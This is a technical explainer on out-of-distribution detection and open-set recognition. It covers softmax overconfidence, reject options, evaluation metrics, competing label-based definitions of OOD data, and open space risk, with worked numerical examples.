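# Out-of-distribution inputs defined by non-overlapping labels, and the open-set recognition assumption

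## Classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and inputs that belong to none of them

A classifier is a machine-learning program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as a species for a photograph or a diagnosis for a scan. Eventually it will receive an input that no label on the list fits, or one so unlike its training examples that its answer is unreliable. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of this and related fields, dates the field's name to 2017.

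The fixed list is the classifier's label set, written Y, and each label in it is a class. Whoever builds the classifier chooses Y in advance by collecting labelled examples of each class, which form the training data. These examples come from a distribution, which describes how often different inputs and labels occur. An input from that distribution is in-distribution (ID), and any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers disagree about which inputs count as OOD, partly because they can see only a finite set of examples from the distribution.

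### From an input to a label

Most image and text classifiers are now neural networks. For each class the network computes a number, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that for logits z₁ to z_K the probability of class k is

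p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Every p_k lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to exactly 1. The classifier outputs the class with the largest.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, is given a photograph of an aeroplane and produces logits of 6, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 407.1. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.991 for cat, 0.007 for dog and 0.002 for truck, so the classifier outputs "cat".

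The softmax formula is working as designed. It divides a total of 1 among three labels and reserves nothing for "something else". If the three logits were equal, each class would get a third, and the output would still be one of the three. Softmax also depends only on the gaps between the logits, not their overall level, so −94, −99 and −100 give the same 0.991. The probability is therefore conditional on the picture showing a cat, a dog or a truck. A picture of an aeroplane doesn't meet that condition, but the probability gives no indication of this.

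In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) blame the closed nature of softmax for deep networks giving known labels to inputs that belong to none of them. In their examples, a network labels a picture of rocks as a baseball and a picture of an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark. They grant that adding an "other" class, trained on assorted pictures, works for uninteresting things the builder can list beforehand, but nobody can collect examples of every object that might turn up. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, raises the same objection to training a network to separate ID from OOD examples, because the network will probably do well on the kinds of OOD data in its training set and fail on other kinds.

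### The closed-world assumption

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside part of the labelled data before training and measure accuracy on that part. This assumes that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Valdenegro-Toro gives a narrower version, in which the classes are fixed in advance and no others exist. Training a model only on cats and dogs, for example, implicitly assumes that the world contains nothing else. The distributional version implies the narrower one, since a class that never occurs in the training distribution cannot occur in use if the distribution stays the same. But the narrower version can hold when the distributional one fails, since a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be given only cats and dogs, but in drawings.

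*Open Horizons* (2025) considers it reasonable to assume that every input belongs to a listed class in restricted settings where the possible classes are well defined and unlikely to change. Its example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The assumption holds there because the people who assembled the collection made sure it did. Outside a benchmark, nobody controls the inputs to that degree. Yang and colleagues mention a food classifier whose users upload selfies, and a self-driving car that encounters a scene unlike any in its training data.

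A study of plankton monitoring shows that a classifier can be accurate on the classes it was trained on and still be confidently wrong about inputs from other classes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained classifiers on three image collections, two from the Baltic Sea and one from a Swiss lake. They left some categories out of training in each collection, including bubbles, fibres and other debris. Accuracy on the trained classes was between 96% and 98%. Any label given to an image from the held-out categories was necessarily wrong, yet the top probability exceeded 0.90 for 28%, 50% and 39% of those images in the three collections.

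The errors were also systematic. Most of the bivalves were classified as gastropods, and many fibres as calanoid copepods, a group of small crustaceans. A water sample full of bivalves would therefore inflate the gastropod count, and collecting more images would not average out the error.

### The option to reject

One remedy is to let the classifier decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the method by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes a model that outputs either a label from Y or an extra symbol for rejection. A rejected case can then go to a human expert. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957.

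Chow's rule rejects an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a smaller loss c. If the top class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting has a lower expected loss whenever p is below 1 − c. With c at 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so the rule accepts the aeroplane, whose top class has probability 0.991. The rule is optimal when the probabilities are correct, but an aeroplane is not a cat, dog or truck, so probabilities that sum to 1 across those three labels can't be correct for it.

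Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons for abstaining. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs on which the model cannot reliably tell its classes apart, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike anything in the training data. The aeroplane calls for novelty rejection, as does OOD detection in general. Yet the best-known OOD detection method relies on the top class probability, which Chow's rule uses for ambiguity rejection.

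### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input a score that measures how unusual it looks, and rejects the input if the score reaches a threshold. Some papers reverse the scale, so that high scores mean familiar inputs and the detector rejects low scores instead. Builders normally set the threshold using ID data, because they have no representative sample of what else may arrive. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) describes the typical choice as a threshold that accepts about 95% of ID inputs.

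Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their method takes the maximum softmax probability, max p_k, and treats a low value as a sign that the input may be misclassified or OOD. The corresponding score of unusualness is 1 − max p_k, which is 0.009 for the aeroplane. The method needs no retraining or OOD examples, only the probabilities the classifier already computes.

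Hendrycks and Gimpel did not assume those probabilities were accurate. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top digit a probability of 91% on average. Real digits tended to receive higher probabilities, so the score could still separate most of the noise from most of the digits. A detector can work with badly inflated probabilities as long as they tend to be lower for OOD inputs than for ID ones.

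### AUROC and FPR95

A detector's usefulness depends on how it orders inputs, so the most common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on that order. The curve plots correct alarms against false ones as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

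Suppose the cat, dog and truck classifier receives 20 ID photographs. Ten score below 0.009, six between 0.01 and 0.04, three between 0.06 and 0.20, and one scores 0.40. A threshold of 0.30 accepts 19, or 95%. The classifier then receives five OOD photographs.

| OOD photograph | Score | ID photographs it outranks, of 20 | Decision at threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.009 | 10 | accept |
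| Bicycle | 0.05 | 16 | accept |
| Horse | 0.45 | 20 | reject |
| Teapot | 0.50 | 20 | reject |
| Tree | 0.60 | 20 | reject |

The OOD photograph has the higher score in 86 of the 100 possible pairs of one OOD and one ID photograph, so the AUROC is 0.86. The detector accepts two of the five OOD photographs, so FPR95 is 40%.

Neither figure depends on how often OOD inputs occur, so detectors are easy to compare, but it is also easy to misread their results. If 10 of every 10,000 inputs are OOD, the detector in the example will reject 6 of them, along with about 500 ID inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and also reported a measure that accounts for the proportions.

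A detector with a good AUROC can also perform badly if its threshold is poorly chosen. On one of the Baltic collections, Chen and colleagues found that the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.92. They then set a threshold meant to catch 95% of the unknown images and used the accepted images to estimate the composition of simulated plankton communities. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible), the error was 0.70, because the detector had rejected so many organisms from known classes. A threshold meant to accept 95% of known images reduced the error to 0.14.

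FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but papers differ on whether the positives are the ID inputs or the OOD ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The table has only five OOD photographs, so catching 95% of them means catching all five. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.009, which also flags ten of the 20 ID photographs and gives an FPR95 of 50% instead of 40%.

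Benchmarks differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022) used ID, and its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), switched to OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD inputs positive but still sets its threshold so that 95% of ID inputs are accepted. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, since swapping the labels and reversing the score leaves it unchanged. For FPR95, it is safest to refer to accepting and rejecting inputs, as *In or Out?* (2023) does. Every FPR95 figure below is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

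### What counts as a correct rejection

By these measures, the maximum softmax probability has worked better than its simplicity would suggest, though its results vary by dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes, but only 0.75 when they trained a text classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested it on five others. Zhang and colleagues ran it on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and got 0.85 on the easier OOD datasets and 0.76 on the harder ones. The best method they applied to the same classifier without retraining it reached 0.96 on the easier datasets but only 0.78 on the harder ones.

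In 2025 Li, Lu and colleagues still described it as highly competitive, even though their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argues against the whole approach. At the low end, *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports 0.55 for unknown types of epileptic seizure, hardly better than chance. The underlying classifier was weak, with accuracy between 0.55 and 0.74 on the seizure types it had learned, and the paper notes that this limits any score computed from the classifier's outputs.

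All of these figures depend on how someone sorted the test inputs into ID and OOD, and that sorting is open to argument. In one experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to label amateur film reviews "positive" or "negative" and used snippets from professional critics as OOD inputs. The baseline scored an AUROC of 0.94. But a snippet that praises a film has a correct label on the list, and the classifier may well output it. Sun and colleagues describe a common practice of drawing OOD data from a distribution whose labels do not overlap with Y, and by that standard the snippet would not be OOD. With the same score and threshold, rejecting it would then be a false alarm instead of the success that Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment counts it as.

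## Out-of-distribution as "no shared labels": the definition and its variants

The standard that rules out the film snippet comes from one sentence in *ReAct*. According to Sun and colleagues, researchers often define OOD data by simulating the unknowns a deployed model will meet, for example with samples from "an irrelevant distribution whose label set has no intersection with" Y. The model should therefore not predict a label for these samples.

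Sun and colleagues describe this as a common way to represent unknown inputs, not as the definition of OOD. Their formal setup puts no condition on the labels of OOD data. It starts with a distribution P over pairs of an input x and a label y. Dropping the labels gives D_in, a distribution over inputs. D_out is a second distribution over inputs that the classifier may receive in use. The detector has to determine which of the two distributions a given input came from. If D_in and D_out are identical, it can do no better than guess at random.

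Other papers turn the practice into the label-disjoint definition, under which an input is OOD when its true label lies outside the classifier's label set. The formal setup lacks the labels this definition needs, because a distribution over inputs has no label set until someone decides what the inputs show.

Huang and Li (2021) had already made those decisions by hand in *MOS* for the ImageNet-1K tests in *ReAct*. They chose 110 plant classes that ImageNet-1K lacks from a collection of more than 5,000 species. They also took 50 categories absent from ImageNet-1K, such as forest and iceberg, from each of two scene collections. They used all of a fourth collection, of textures. Sun and colleagues also tuned *ReAct* on images of random noise, which have no true label.

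### Earlier wordings

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), Liang, Li and Srikant defined the problem without a condition on labels. They assumed two distinct distributions over images and asked whether a detector could identify which one an image came from. They mentioned "irrelevant" inputs, but only as one kind of input on which networks are overconfident.

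In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) define an example as OOD if it comes from a distribution whose inputs are distributed differently from the training inputs and whose labels don't overlap with the training labels. They credit this definition to earlier research on open-world machine learning, including Bendale and Boult's paper on rejecting unknown classes. The no-shared-labels condition therefore seems to have reached OOD detection from open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from unknown ones.

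The condition that no labels are shared is easy to break. Sehwag and colleagues observe that a CIFAR-10 classifier has no class for digits, mushrooms or buildings, and conclude that both MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet can supply OOD data. MNIST meets the condition, but only part of ImageNet does, because ImageNet also contains many breeds of dog and "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class.

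The idea that a model should make no prediction on OOD inputs has a separate history. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that an input which differs from the training data "should not be predicted by the model". *ReAct* uses the same phrase, but gives the input's label as the reason rather than its unfamiliarity. Yixuan Li worked on both papers, as well as the 2017 paper and *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020). The revised version of that last paper cites Sehwag's team and assumes both that the two distributions are "sufficiently different" and that their label sets are disjoint.

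### The definition in symbols

In their survey, Yang and colleagues define OOD detection as detecting test samples from a distribution other than the training distribution, and add that the meaning of "distribution" depends on the application. For most tasks they take it to be the distribution of labels, so that OOD samples should not share labels with the training data. They write the condition as

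P(Y) ≠ P′(Y)

Here Y stands for the label of a random input, not for the label set. P(Y) describes how often each label occurs in the training distribution, and P′(Y) describes how often it occurs in the distribution whose inputs the detector should catch. Under this setup, detection must also not reduce the classifier's accuracy on known classes.

The survey also defines OOD samples more loosely, as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Yang and colleagues think this amounts to the label condition for an ordinary image classifier, because people expect it to handle known classes in new styles. They make exceptions for a game-playing program tied to one environment, and for medical or privacy-sensitive systems that should answer only on data exactly like their training data. In these cases, any change in the inputs may count as OOD.

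Set notation brings out the label condition better than the inequality does. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives ID and OOD data their own sets of classes and requires that the two sets not overlap. Zhang and colleagues, in OpenOOD v1.5, let the second set be everything outside the first:

Y_OOD = {y : y ∉ Y_ID}

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Y_ID contains airplane, bird, truck and seven other classes, while Y_OOD contains classes such as apple and mountain. The set of unknown classes is unbounded, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, so any benchmark can test only a few of them.

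Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work, so they proposed one that also covers tasks without classes. If the task is to rate how positive a film review is, for instance, a sentence that has nothing to do with films should be OOD. Their Definition 1 compares two distributions over pairs (x, y). D_OOD is out-of-distribution with respect to D_ID if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region R of such pairs with

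P_OOD(R) > δ, and P_ID(R) < ε for every ε > 0

The only probability smaller than every positive number is zero. So for any share of D_OOD below 100%, such as 90% or 99.9%, some region must contain more than that share of D_OOD and none of D_ID. One example is a picture of a car given to an animal classifier, since the animal data never contains a car picture labeled "car".

The simplest version of the definition applies to a single input and needs no second distribution. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) assumes a function f that gives every input its true label, and defines an input x as out-of-distribution if f(x) is not among the labels in the training data.

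### Where the versions disagree

OOD inputs can also be defined without reference to classes. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) count an input as OOD if it comes from the distribution D_out, whatever it shows. One assumption they study is that D_in and D_out have disjoint supports, which means roughly that no input can come from both.

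The table applies the four conditions to five cases. The first three involve a classifier trained on photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. The fourth involves a face classifier that has a label for only one of two identical twins. The fifth involves a wildlife classifier whose training sample happened not to include a rare species.

| What arrives in use | P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) | True label outside Y | Definition 1 | No inputs in common |
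|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 90% cats and 10% dogs | yes | no | no | no |
| Sketches, half cats and half dogs | no | no | yes | yes |
| Photographs of horses | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Photographs of the unlisted twin | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The rare species, in the same place as before | no | yes | no | no |

No two columns match, and only the horses meet all four conditions.

When 90% of the photographs show cats, the label frequencies have changed from 50/50 to 90/10, so P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) although no new label has appeared. This inequality is too weak on its own because it follows from disjoint label sets but can also hold when the sets overlap. The survey's wording about overlapping labels excludes this case. Definition 1 excludes it too. Cats are 5/9 as common in the training distribution as in use, and dogs are five times as common, so any region that contains a share δ of the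 new distribution contains at least 5/9 of δ of the old one, which is not zero.

OpenOOD v1.5 is inconsistent about whether the sketches are OOD. If the training distribution contains no sketches, the region of sketches paired with the label "cat" or "dog" contains none of D_ID, so Definition 1 makes them OOD. Yet Zhang and colleagues count images in a changed style (covariate shift) as ID so long as their labels belong to Y_ID, and say that a classifier should recognise a blurry dog as a dog. They also write that a model certainly cannot make a prediction on data with almost no probability under its training distribution, which is too strong, since some classifiers do recognise sketches. Their benchmark separates ID from OOD by label, and Definition 1 would need an extra clause to agree with it.

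The twins example shows that labels can be disjoint even when inputs overlap. No photograph is paired with the unlisted twin's name in the training distribution, so Definition 1 holds. But a detector receives only the photograph, which could equally be of the listed twin.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise the general form of this problem in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*. They state the usual setup as a joint distribution over inputs and a single OOD label y_o that is not among the ID labels. They object that this does not specify how inputs relate to labels, as long trunks do to elephants and round wheels do to cars. Without such a link, D_out could contain exactly the same inputs as D_in, each labelled y_o. The label sets would still be disjoint, so the definition would apply, even though the best detector would be the coin flip that Sun and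 colleagues mention.

The rare species is the reverse case, an input from the training distribution whose label is missing from Y. Suppose one in every 10,000 animals passing a camera belongs to the species, and the builder labels 5,000 photographs. The chance that none of them shows the species is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61%. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* proves that if a distribution has at least two labels and the training data are a finite random sample from it, there is always some chance that a new input has a label absent from the sample. The chance is tiny when there are few labels and all are common, but not when there are many rare ones. Sun and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that every label in P belongs to Y.

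Such differences are easy to miss because authors use the same words for different conditions. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, treat "out-of-label" and "out-of-distribution" as separate problems and set aside the out-of-label problem. According to Yang and colleagues, most of the field uses "out-of-distribution" to mean "out-of-label".

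### Mixtures in use

A deployed classifier doesn't receive a stream made up entirely of unknown classes. Garov and Chaudhuri model what it does receive as a mixture,

D_α = (1 − α) D_in + α D_out

in which α is the probability that an input is OOD. The label-disjoint definition describes D_out, one component of this stream. It does not describe the stream as a whole, whose labels include all the known classes. Nor does Definition 1, since any region with nearly all of the stream in it also contains some of D_in. The inequality P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) does hold for the stream as a whole, but that is no help, because it would make the cats in the stream OOD along with the horses. To say which inputs a detector should reject, one has to apply the definition to the components or to each input separately.

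The definition also leaves α open. Garov and Chaudhuri split a detector's error rate into two parts:

error = (1 − α) × (share of ID inputs rejected) + α × (share of OOD inputs accepted)

Chen, Li and colleagues set α to one half when they measure error. The detector in the earlier example, which rejected 5% of ID inputs and accepted 40% of OOD inputs, then has an error rate of 22.5%. If only one input in 1,000 is OOD, the detector's error rate is 5%, whereas accepting every input would give an error rate of 0.1%. At that frequency, the detector is worth using only if accepting an OOD input is more than about 83 times as bad as rejecting an ID one.

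The same choice is hidden in OpenOOD v1.5's Definition 2, which states the goal of detection. Zhang and colleagues ask for the detector that minimises open space risk, a quantity they adapt from open-set recognition. In their version it is

R = (share of OOD inputs accepted) / (share of OOD inputs accepted + share of ID inputs accepted)

For the example detector, R is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 0.30. This is the fraction of accepted inputs that would be OOD if OOD and ID inputs were equally common. If only one input in 1,000 were OOD, the fraction would be about 0.04%. A detector can also reduce R to zero by rejecting every input except a few that are clearly ID. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance on the classifier's original task also matters, and that researchers use measures such as AUROC in practice.

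*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a setting where the training set also includes unlabelled data from both known and unknown classes. The paper calls this more realistic than the older assumption that all such extra data are OOD. The unknown classes in the unlabelled data may differ from those in the test data.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues also let the label set change over time. Their system receives a continuous stream of known and unknown objects, groups the unknown ones and learns new classes from them, so they index each set of classes by time step. Under the label-disjoint definition, a kind of object could then change from OOD to ID when the system learns its class, even though it looks the same.

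### Why no prediction can be right

The "therefore" in the *ReAct* sentence compresses an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. The input's true label is not in Y.
2. The classifier can output only labels in Y.
3. So any label it outputs is wrong.
4. A wrong label costs more than a rejection.
5. So the classifier should reject the input.

The first three steps are hard to dispute if every input has exactly one correct label. They don't depend on how the classifier works or how accurate it is on known classes, and more training on those classes would not help. This is the main attraction of the label-disjoint definition. A cat-dog classifier can't be right about a picture of a horse, while whether it should answer for a blurred or unusual picture of a cat depends on how good it is.

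*Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024), a survey, starts from the slightly different premise that OOD inputs have no ground-truth label, so any prediction is wrong and the error cannot be corrected once the model is in use. This is true of random noise, but a horse does have a label, which is missing from Y. Both premises support rejecting OOD inputs. The difference matters after rejection, because the survey's suggested remedy, retraining the model to accommodate the new class, makes sense for horses but not for noise.

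The fourth step, which is about consequences, doesn't follow from the definition. Suppose a self-driving car's classifier knows trucks but not buses. If it labels a bus "truck", the label is wrong, but the car may still brake correctly, whereas rejecting the input might make the car hand control to a driver who isn't paying attention. The label-disjoint definition treats labeling the bus "truck" and labeling it "shadow" as equally wrong.

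Chow's rule, which assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and c to a rejection, makes the fourth step precise. If the input certainly belongs to an unknown class, answering incurs a loss of 1, so rejecting is better whenever c is below 1. In practice this is never certain, so let q be the probability that the input belongs to some known class. Let p be the top softmax probability, generously assuming it is correct for inputs from known classes. The top label is then right with probability q × p, and the classifier should answer only if q × p is at least 1 − c. For the aeroplane photograph, with p at 0.991 and c at 0.1, q would have to be at least 0.9 / 0.991, or about 0.91. A detector has to estimate q, since softmax supplies only p.

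The argument justifies rejecting every input from an unknown class, but it doesn't justify accepting every input from a known class, since the classifier can get those wrong too.

### What "irrelevant" adds

The argument doesn't require the distribution to be "irrelevant". A cat-dog classifier is wrong about a wolf for the same reason that it is wrong about a teapot. Sun and colleagues don't define "irrelevant", and the phrase "sufficiently different" in the paper by Chen, Li and colleagues is no more exact. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024), which shares two of *ReAct*'s three authors, defines the task without the word. The predictor outputs either a known class or the symbol "ood", and it must output "ood" for inputs from another distribution with an unknown class.

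In practice, "irrelevant" describes how far the test data are from the known classes. Du and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. A Scottish Fold, another cat breed, is "near" OOD, and a dog is "far" OOD. Both have labels outside Y, but "irrelevant" fits the dog better. Liang, Li and Srikant measured the distance between several pairs of image datasets and found detection harder when the OOD images were more similar to the ID ones. On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues found that training with class labels rather than without them improved AUROC by 12.3% for near OOD data and by 6.06% for far. So a detector depends less on knowing the classes when the test data are very different from the training data, even though the classes define what it should detect.

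Irrelevance also depends on the label set. In an example from Huang and Li, a picture of a truck has little in common with any class of a classifier trained only on plants and marine animals. As the number of classes grows, fewer things are unlike all of them. When Huang and Li increased the number of ImageNet classes from 50 to 1,000, the average FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability rose from 17% to 77%.

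In its everyday sense, "irrelevant" describes a selfie sent to a food classifier, because nobody needs the classifier to identify it. But Sun and colleagues introduce the problem with an autonomous vehicle that fails to recognise an object on the road because its training data contained no objects of that kind. Although the object's label is outside Y, the object is relevant because the car may crash into it.

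## The open-set assumption and how open-set recognition formalised it

Researchers in open-set recognition plan for objects like the one on the road. They assume that inputs from unknown classes can appear after training. This open-set assumption does not restrict how often such inputs appear or how much they resemble the known classes.

Some tasks have always needed this assumption. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) gives the example of authorship attribution, where the real author of a text may not be among the candidates. The same problem arises when face recognition is used with a watch list, because most people who pass a camera are not on the list. Researchers had rules for testing such systems but no formal definition of the problem until Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues published one in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013).

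### Known and unknown negatives

Scheirer and colleagues simplify the problem by taking one class of interest at a time, such as "dog". The training data contain positive examples of that class and negative examples from other known classes, such as frogs and birds. Owls and raccoons belong to a larger universe of unknown classes, which appear only in testing. Researchers don't have to list all the unknown classes, but a test has to include some, so they usually take a few classes they have examples of, leave them out of training, and test the classifier on them.

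We can infer little from the frogs and birds about what other inputs may arrive. Scheirer and colleagues quote an adaptation of Tolstoy in which positive examples are all alike but each negative example is negative "in its own way". They also assume that an input is either positive or negative, never both, which rules out nested classes such as "dog" and "poodle".

Ideally, one would choose the rule with the lowest expected loss over all inputs and labels. Calculating that loss requires their joint distribution, which nobody has, so the usual substitute is the average error on the training data, or empirical risk. But what the rule does where there are no training data does not affect that average. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known data "open space". They argue that there is no good basis for labelling any input there "dog", and that a learning method should use this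 fact.

### Open space risk

Let f(x) be 1 if the rule recognises input x as a dog and 0 if it doesn't. Let O be the open space and S a large ball that contains both O and the positive training examples. Open space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The numerator is the volume of open space that the rule labels "dog", and the denominator is the total volume that it labels "dog".

The definition does not specify how far from the data open space begins. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition*, draw a ball of radius r around each training example of a known class and count everything outside these balls as open space.

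Suppose each input is a single number, the three training dogs are at 4, 5 and 6, and a training bird is at 0. With r = 1, everything from 3 to 7 is near a dog. Let S run from −95 to 105. A rule that puts its boundary midway between the bird and the nearest dog labels everything above 2 as "dog". That region has length 103, of which 99 is open space, so the rule's open space risk is 99/103, or about 0.96. A rule that accepts only inputs between 3.5 and 7.5 has an open space risk of 0.5/4, or 0.125. Both rules classify all four training examples correctly, so they have the same empirical risk.

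Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as the task of finding the rule f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ × R_E(f)

where R_E is the empirical risk and λ sets how much it counts. The test data must also include at least one unknown class. Without the second term, the best rule would accept almost nothing, and without the first, the two rules in the example would tie.

They justify using volume with the principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer one. No probability distribution can be constant over unlimited space and still add up to 1, so they compare volumes inside a finite ball. They present the ratio as only one possible measure of the risk, and it ignores how often inputs fall in each part of the space.

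### Why a linear classifier accepts unlimited space

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the flat surface that leaves the widest gap between them. If one class is "dog", the SVM labels every input on that side "dog", however far the input is from the boundary. In the illustration by Scheirer and colleagues, a raccoon gets the label "dog" because it falls on the dogs' side of a boundary chosen to separate dogs only from frogs and birds.

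To estimate the risk, they put a ball of radius r around the training data inside a larger ball of radius R. The share of the "dog" side that lies outside the inner ball is about 1 − (r/R)^d, where d is the number of features. With two features and an outer ball ten times as wide as the inner one, the share is 99%. One of their image descriptions has 3,780 features, and the share is then almost exactly 100% even if the outer ball is only 1% wider. With that many features, nearly all the volume is far from the data, whether or not any real photographs fall there.

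Their solution, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first and accepts only what lies between them.

1. Train an ordinary linear SVM and compute each training example's score, which measures its position relative to the boundary.
2. Place one plane at the lowest score of any positive example and the other at the highest.
3. Move the planes past one example at a time, as long as this reduces the sum of open space risk and training error.
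4. Shift each plane a little further, by an amount that depends on settings the user chooses.

The machine uses a simpler formula for open space risk. If w is the distance between the planes and w₊ is the distance needed to hold all the positive examples, the main part of the formula is w/w₊ + w₊/w. This equals 2 when the planes just fit the positive examples, and 2.5 when w is either twice or half of w₊. The formula therefore penalises a rule for accepting too little as well as too much.

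Two boundaries leave a finite interval in the one-feature example, but with two features they leave an endless strip, most of which is far from any dog. Scheirer and colleagues put the strip's risk at zero in the limit because its share of the ball shrinks to nothing as the ball grows. But their own ratio divides by the space labelled "dog", not by the whole ball, and on that ratio the strip's risk approaches 1. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, likewise object that the accepted space is still unbounded and the risk remains.

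The second boundary still helped. Scheirer and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of object photographs and took the negative test images from another. In their smaller experiment, each classifier was trained on 70 images of its own class and 14 from each of five others, then tested on 30 positives and 435 negatives from 87 classes. They compared classifiers by F-measure, which combines the share of accepted images that are positive with the share of positives that are accepted. Accuracy would have been misleading, since a classifier that accepts only one of 100 positives and rejects all 100,000 negatives is 99.9% accurate but has an F-measure of 0.02. The 1-vs-set machines did significantly better than ordinary linear SVMs in all but one comparison.

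Later methods do limit the accepted region. Geng and colleagues describe a 2014 follow-up in which the probability of belonging to a class has to fall as an input moves away from the known data, so rejecting inputs below a threshold leaves an accepted region of finite size. Bendale and Boult extended the result to sums of such probabilities, proving that some threshold always reduces open space risk to zero. They add that the system may hardly generalise beyond its training examples at this threshold.

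They also warn that a reject option doesn't by itself control the risk. Suppose a classifier assigns each input to the class whose average is nearest and uses softmax to turn the distances into probabilities. If an input is far from every average, the nearest class usually still gets a probability close to 1, so a threshold on that probability accepts the input.

### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues measure how far a problem is from the closed-world case with a quantity they call openness:

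openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)]

The target classes are those the system should identify, and the test classes are all those that appear in testing, whether known or unknown. If a classifier is trained on six classes, has to identify all six, and is tested on ten, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 13%. With 100 test classes, it is 1 − √(12/106), or about 66%. Openness is zero if no unknown classes appear. Scheirer and colleagues took the square root so that openness would not approach 100% with only a moderate number of classes.

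Geng and colleagues changed the formula because it can give a negative result. With three target classes, ten training classes and 15 test classes, it gives 1 − √(20/18), or about −5%. They replaced the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 11% in this case. In most studies, the classifier has to identify every class it was trained on, so the two formulas agree.

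In Scheirer and colleagues' experiments, the openness value depends heavily on how many classes count as targets. With 88 classes in all, they reported openness of 42% when training included 30 negative classes and 82% when it included three. These figures match their formula if all 88 classes count as targets, although each classifier had only one class to recognise. With a single target, the first figure would be below 20%.

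Openness is also a poor measure of how hard a problem is. It is based on the number of classes and doesn't account for how common or similar they are. With 100 unknown classes, openness is 29% for a classifier that knows 50 classes and only 2% for one that knows 1,000. Yet Huang and Li found that detection became much harder as the number of known classes grew from 50 to 1,000.

Openness also affects which inputs some systems accept. According to Geng and colleagues, the designers of the 2014 method recommend setting one of its thresholds at half the openness. With six known classes, the threshold is about 0.07 if ten classes appear in use and 0.33 if 100 do. The user therefore has to guess how many unknown classes there are.

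### Four kinds of class

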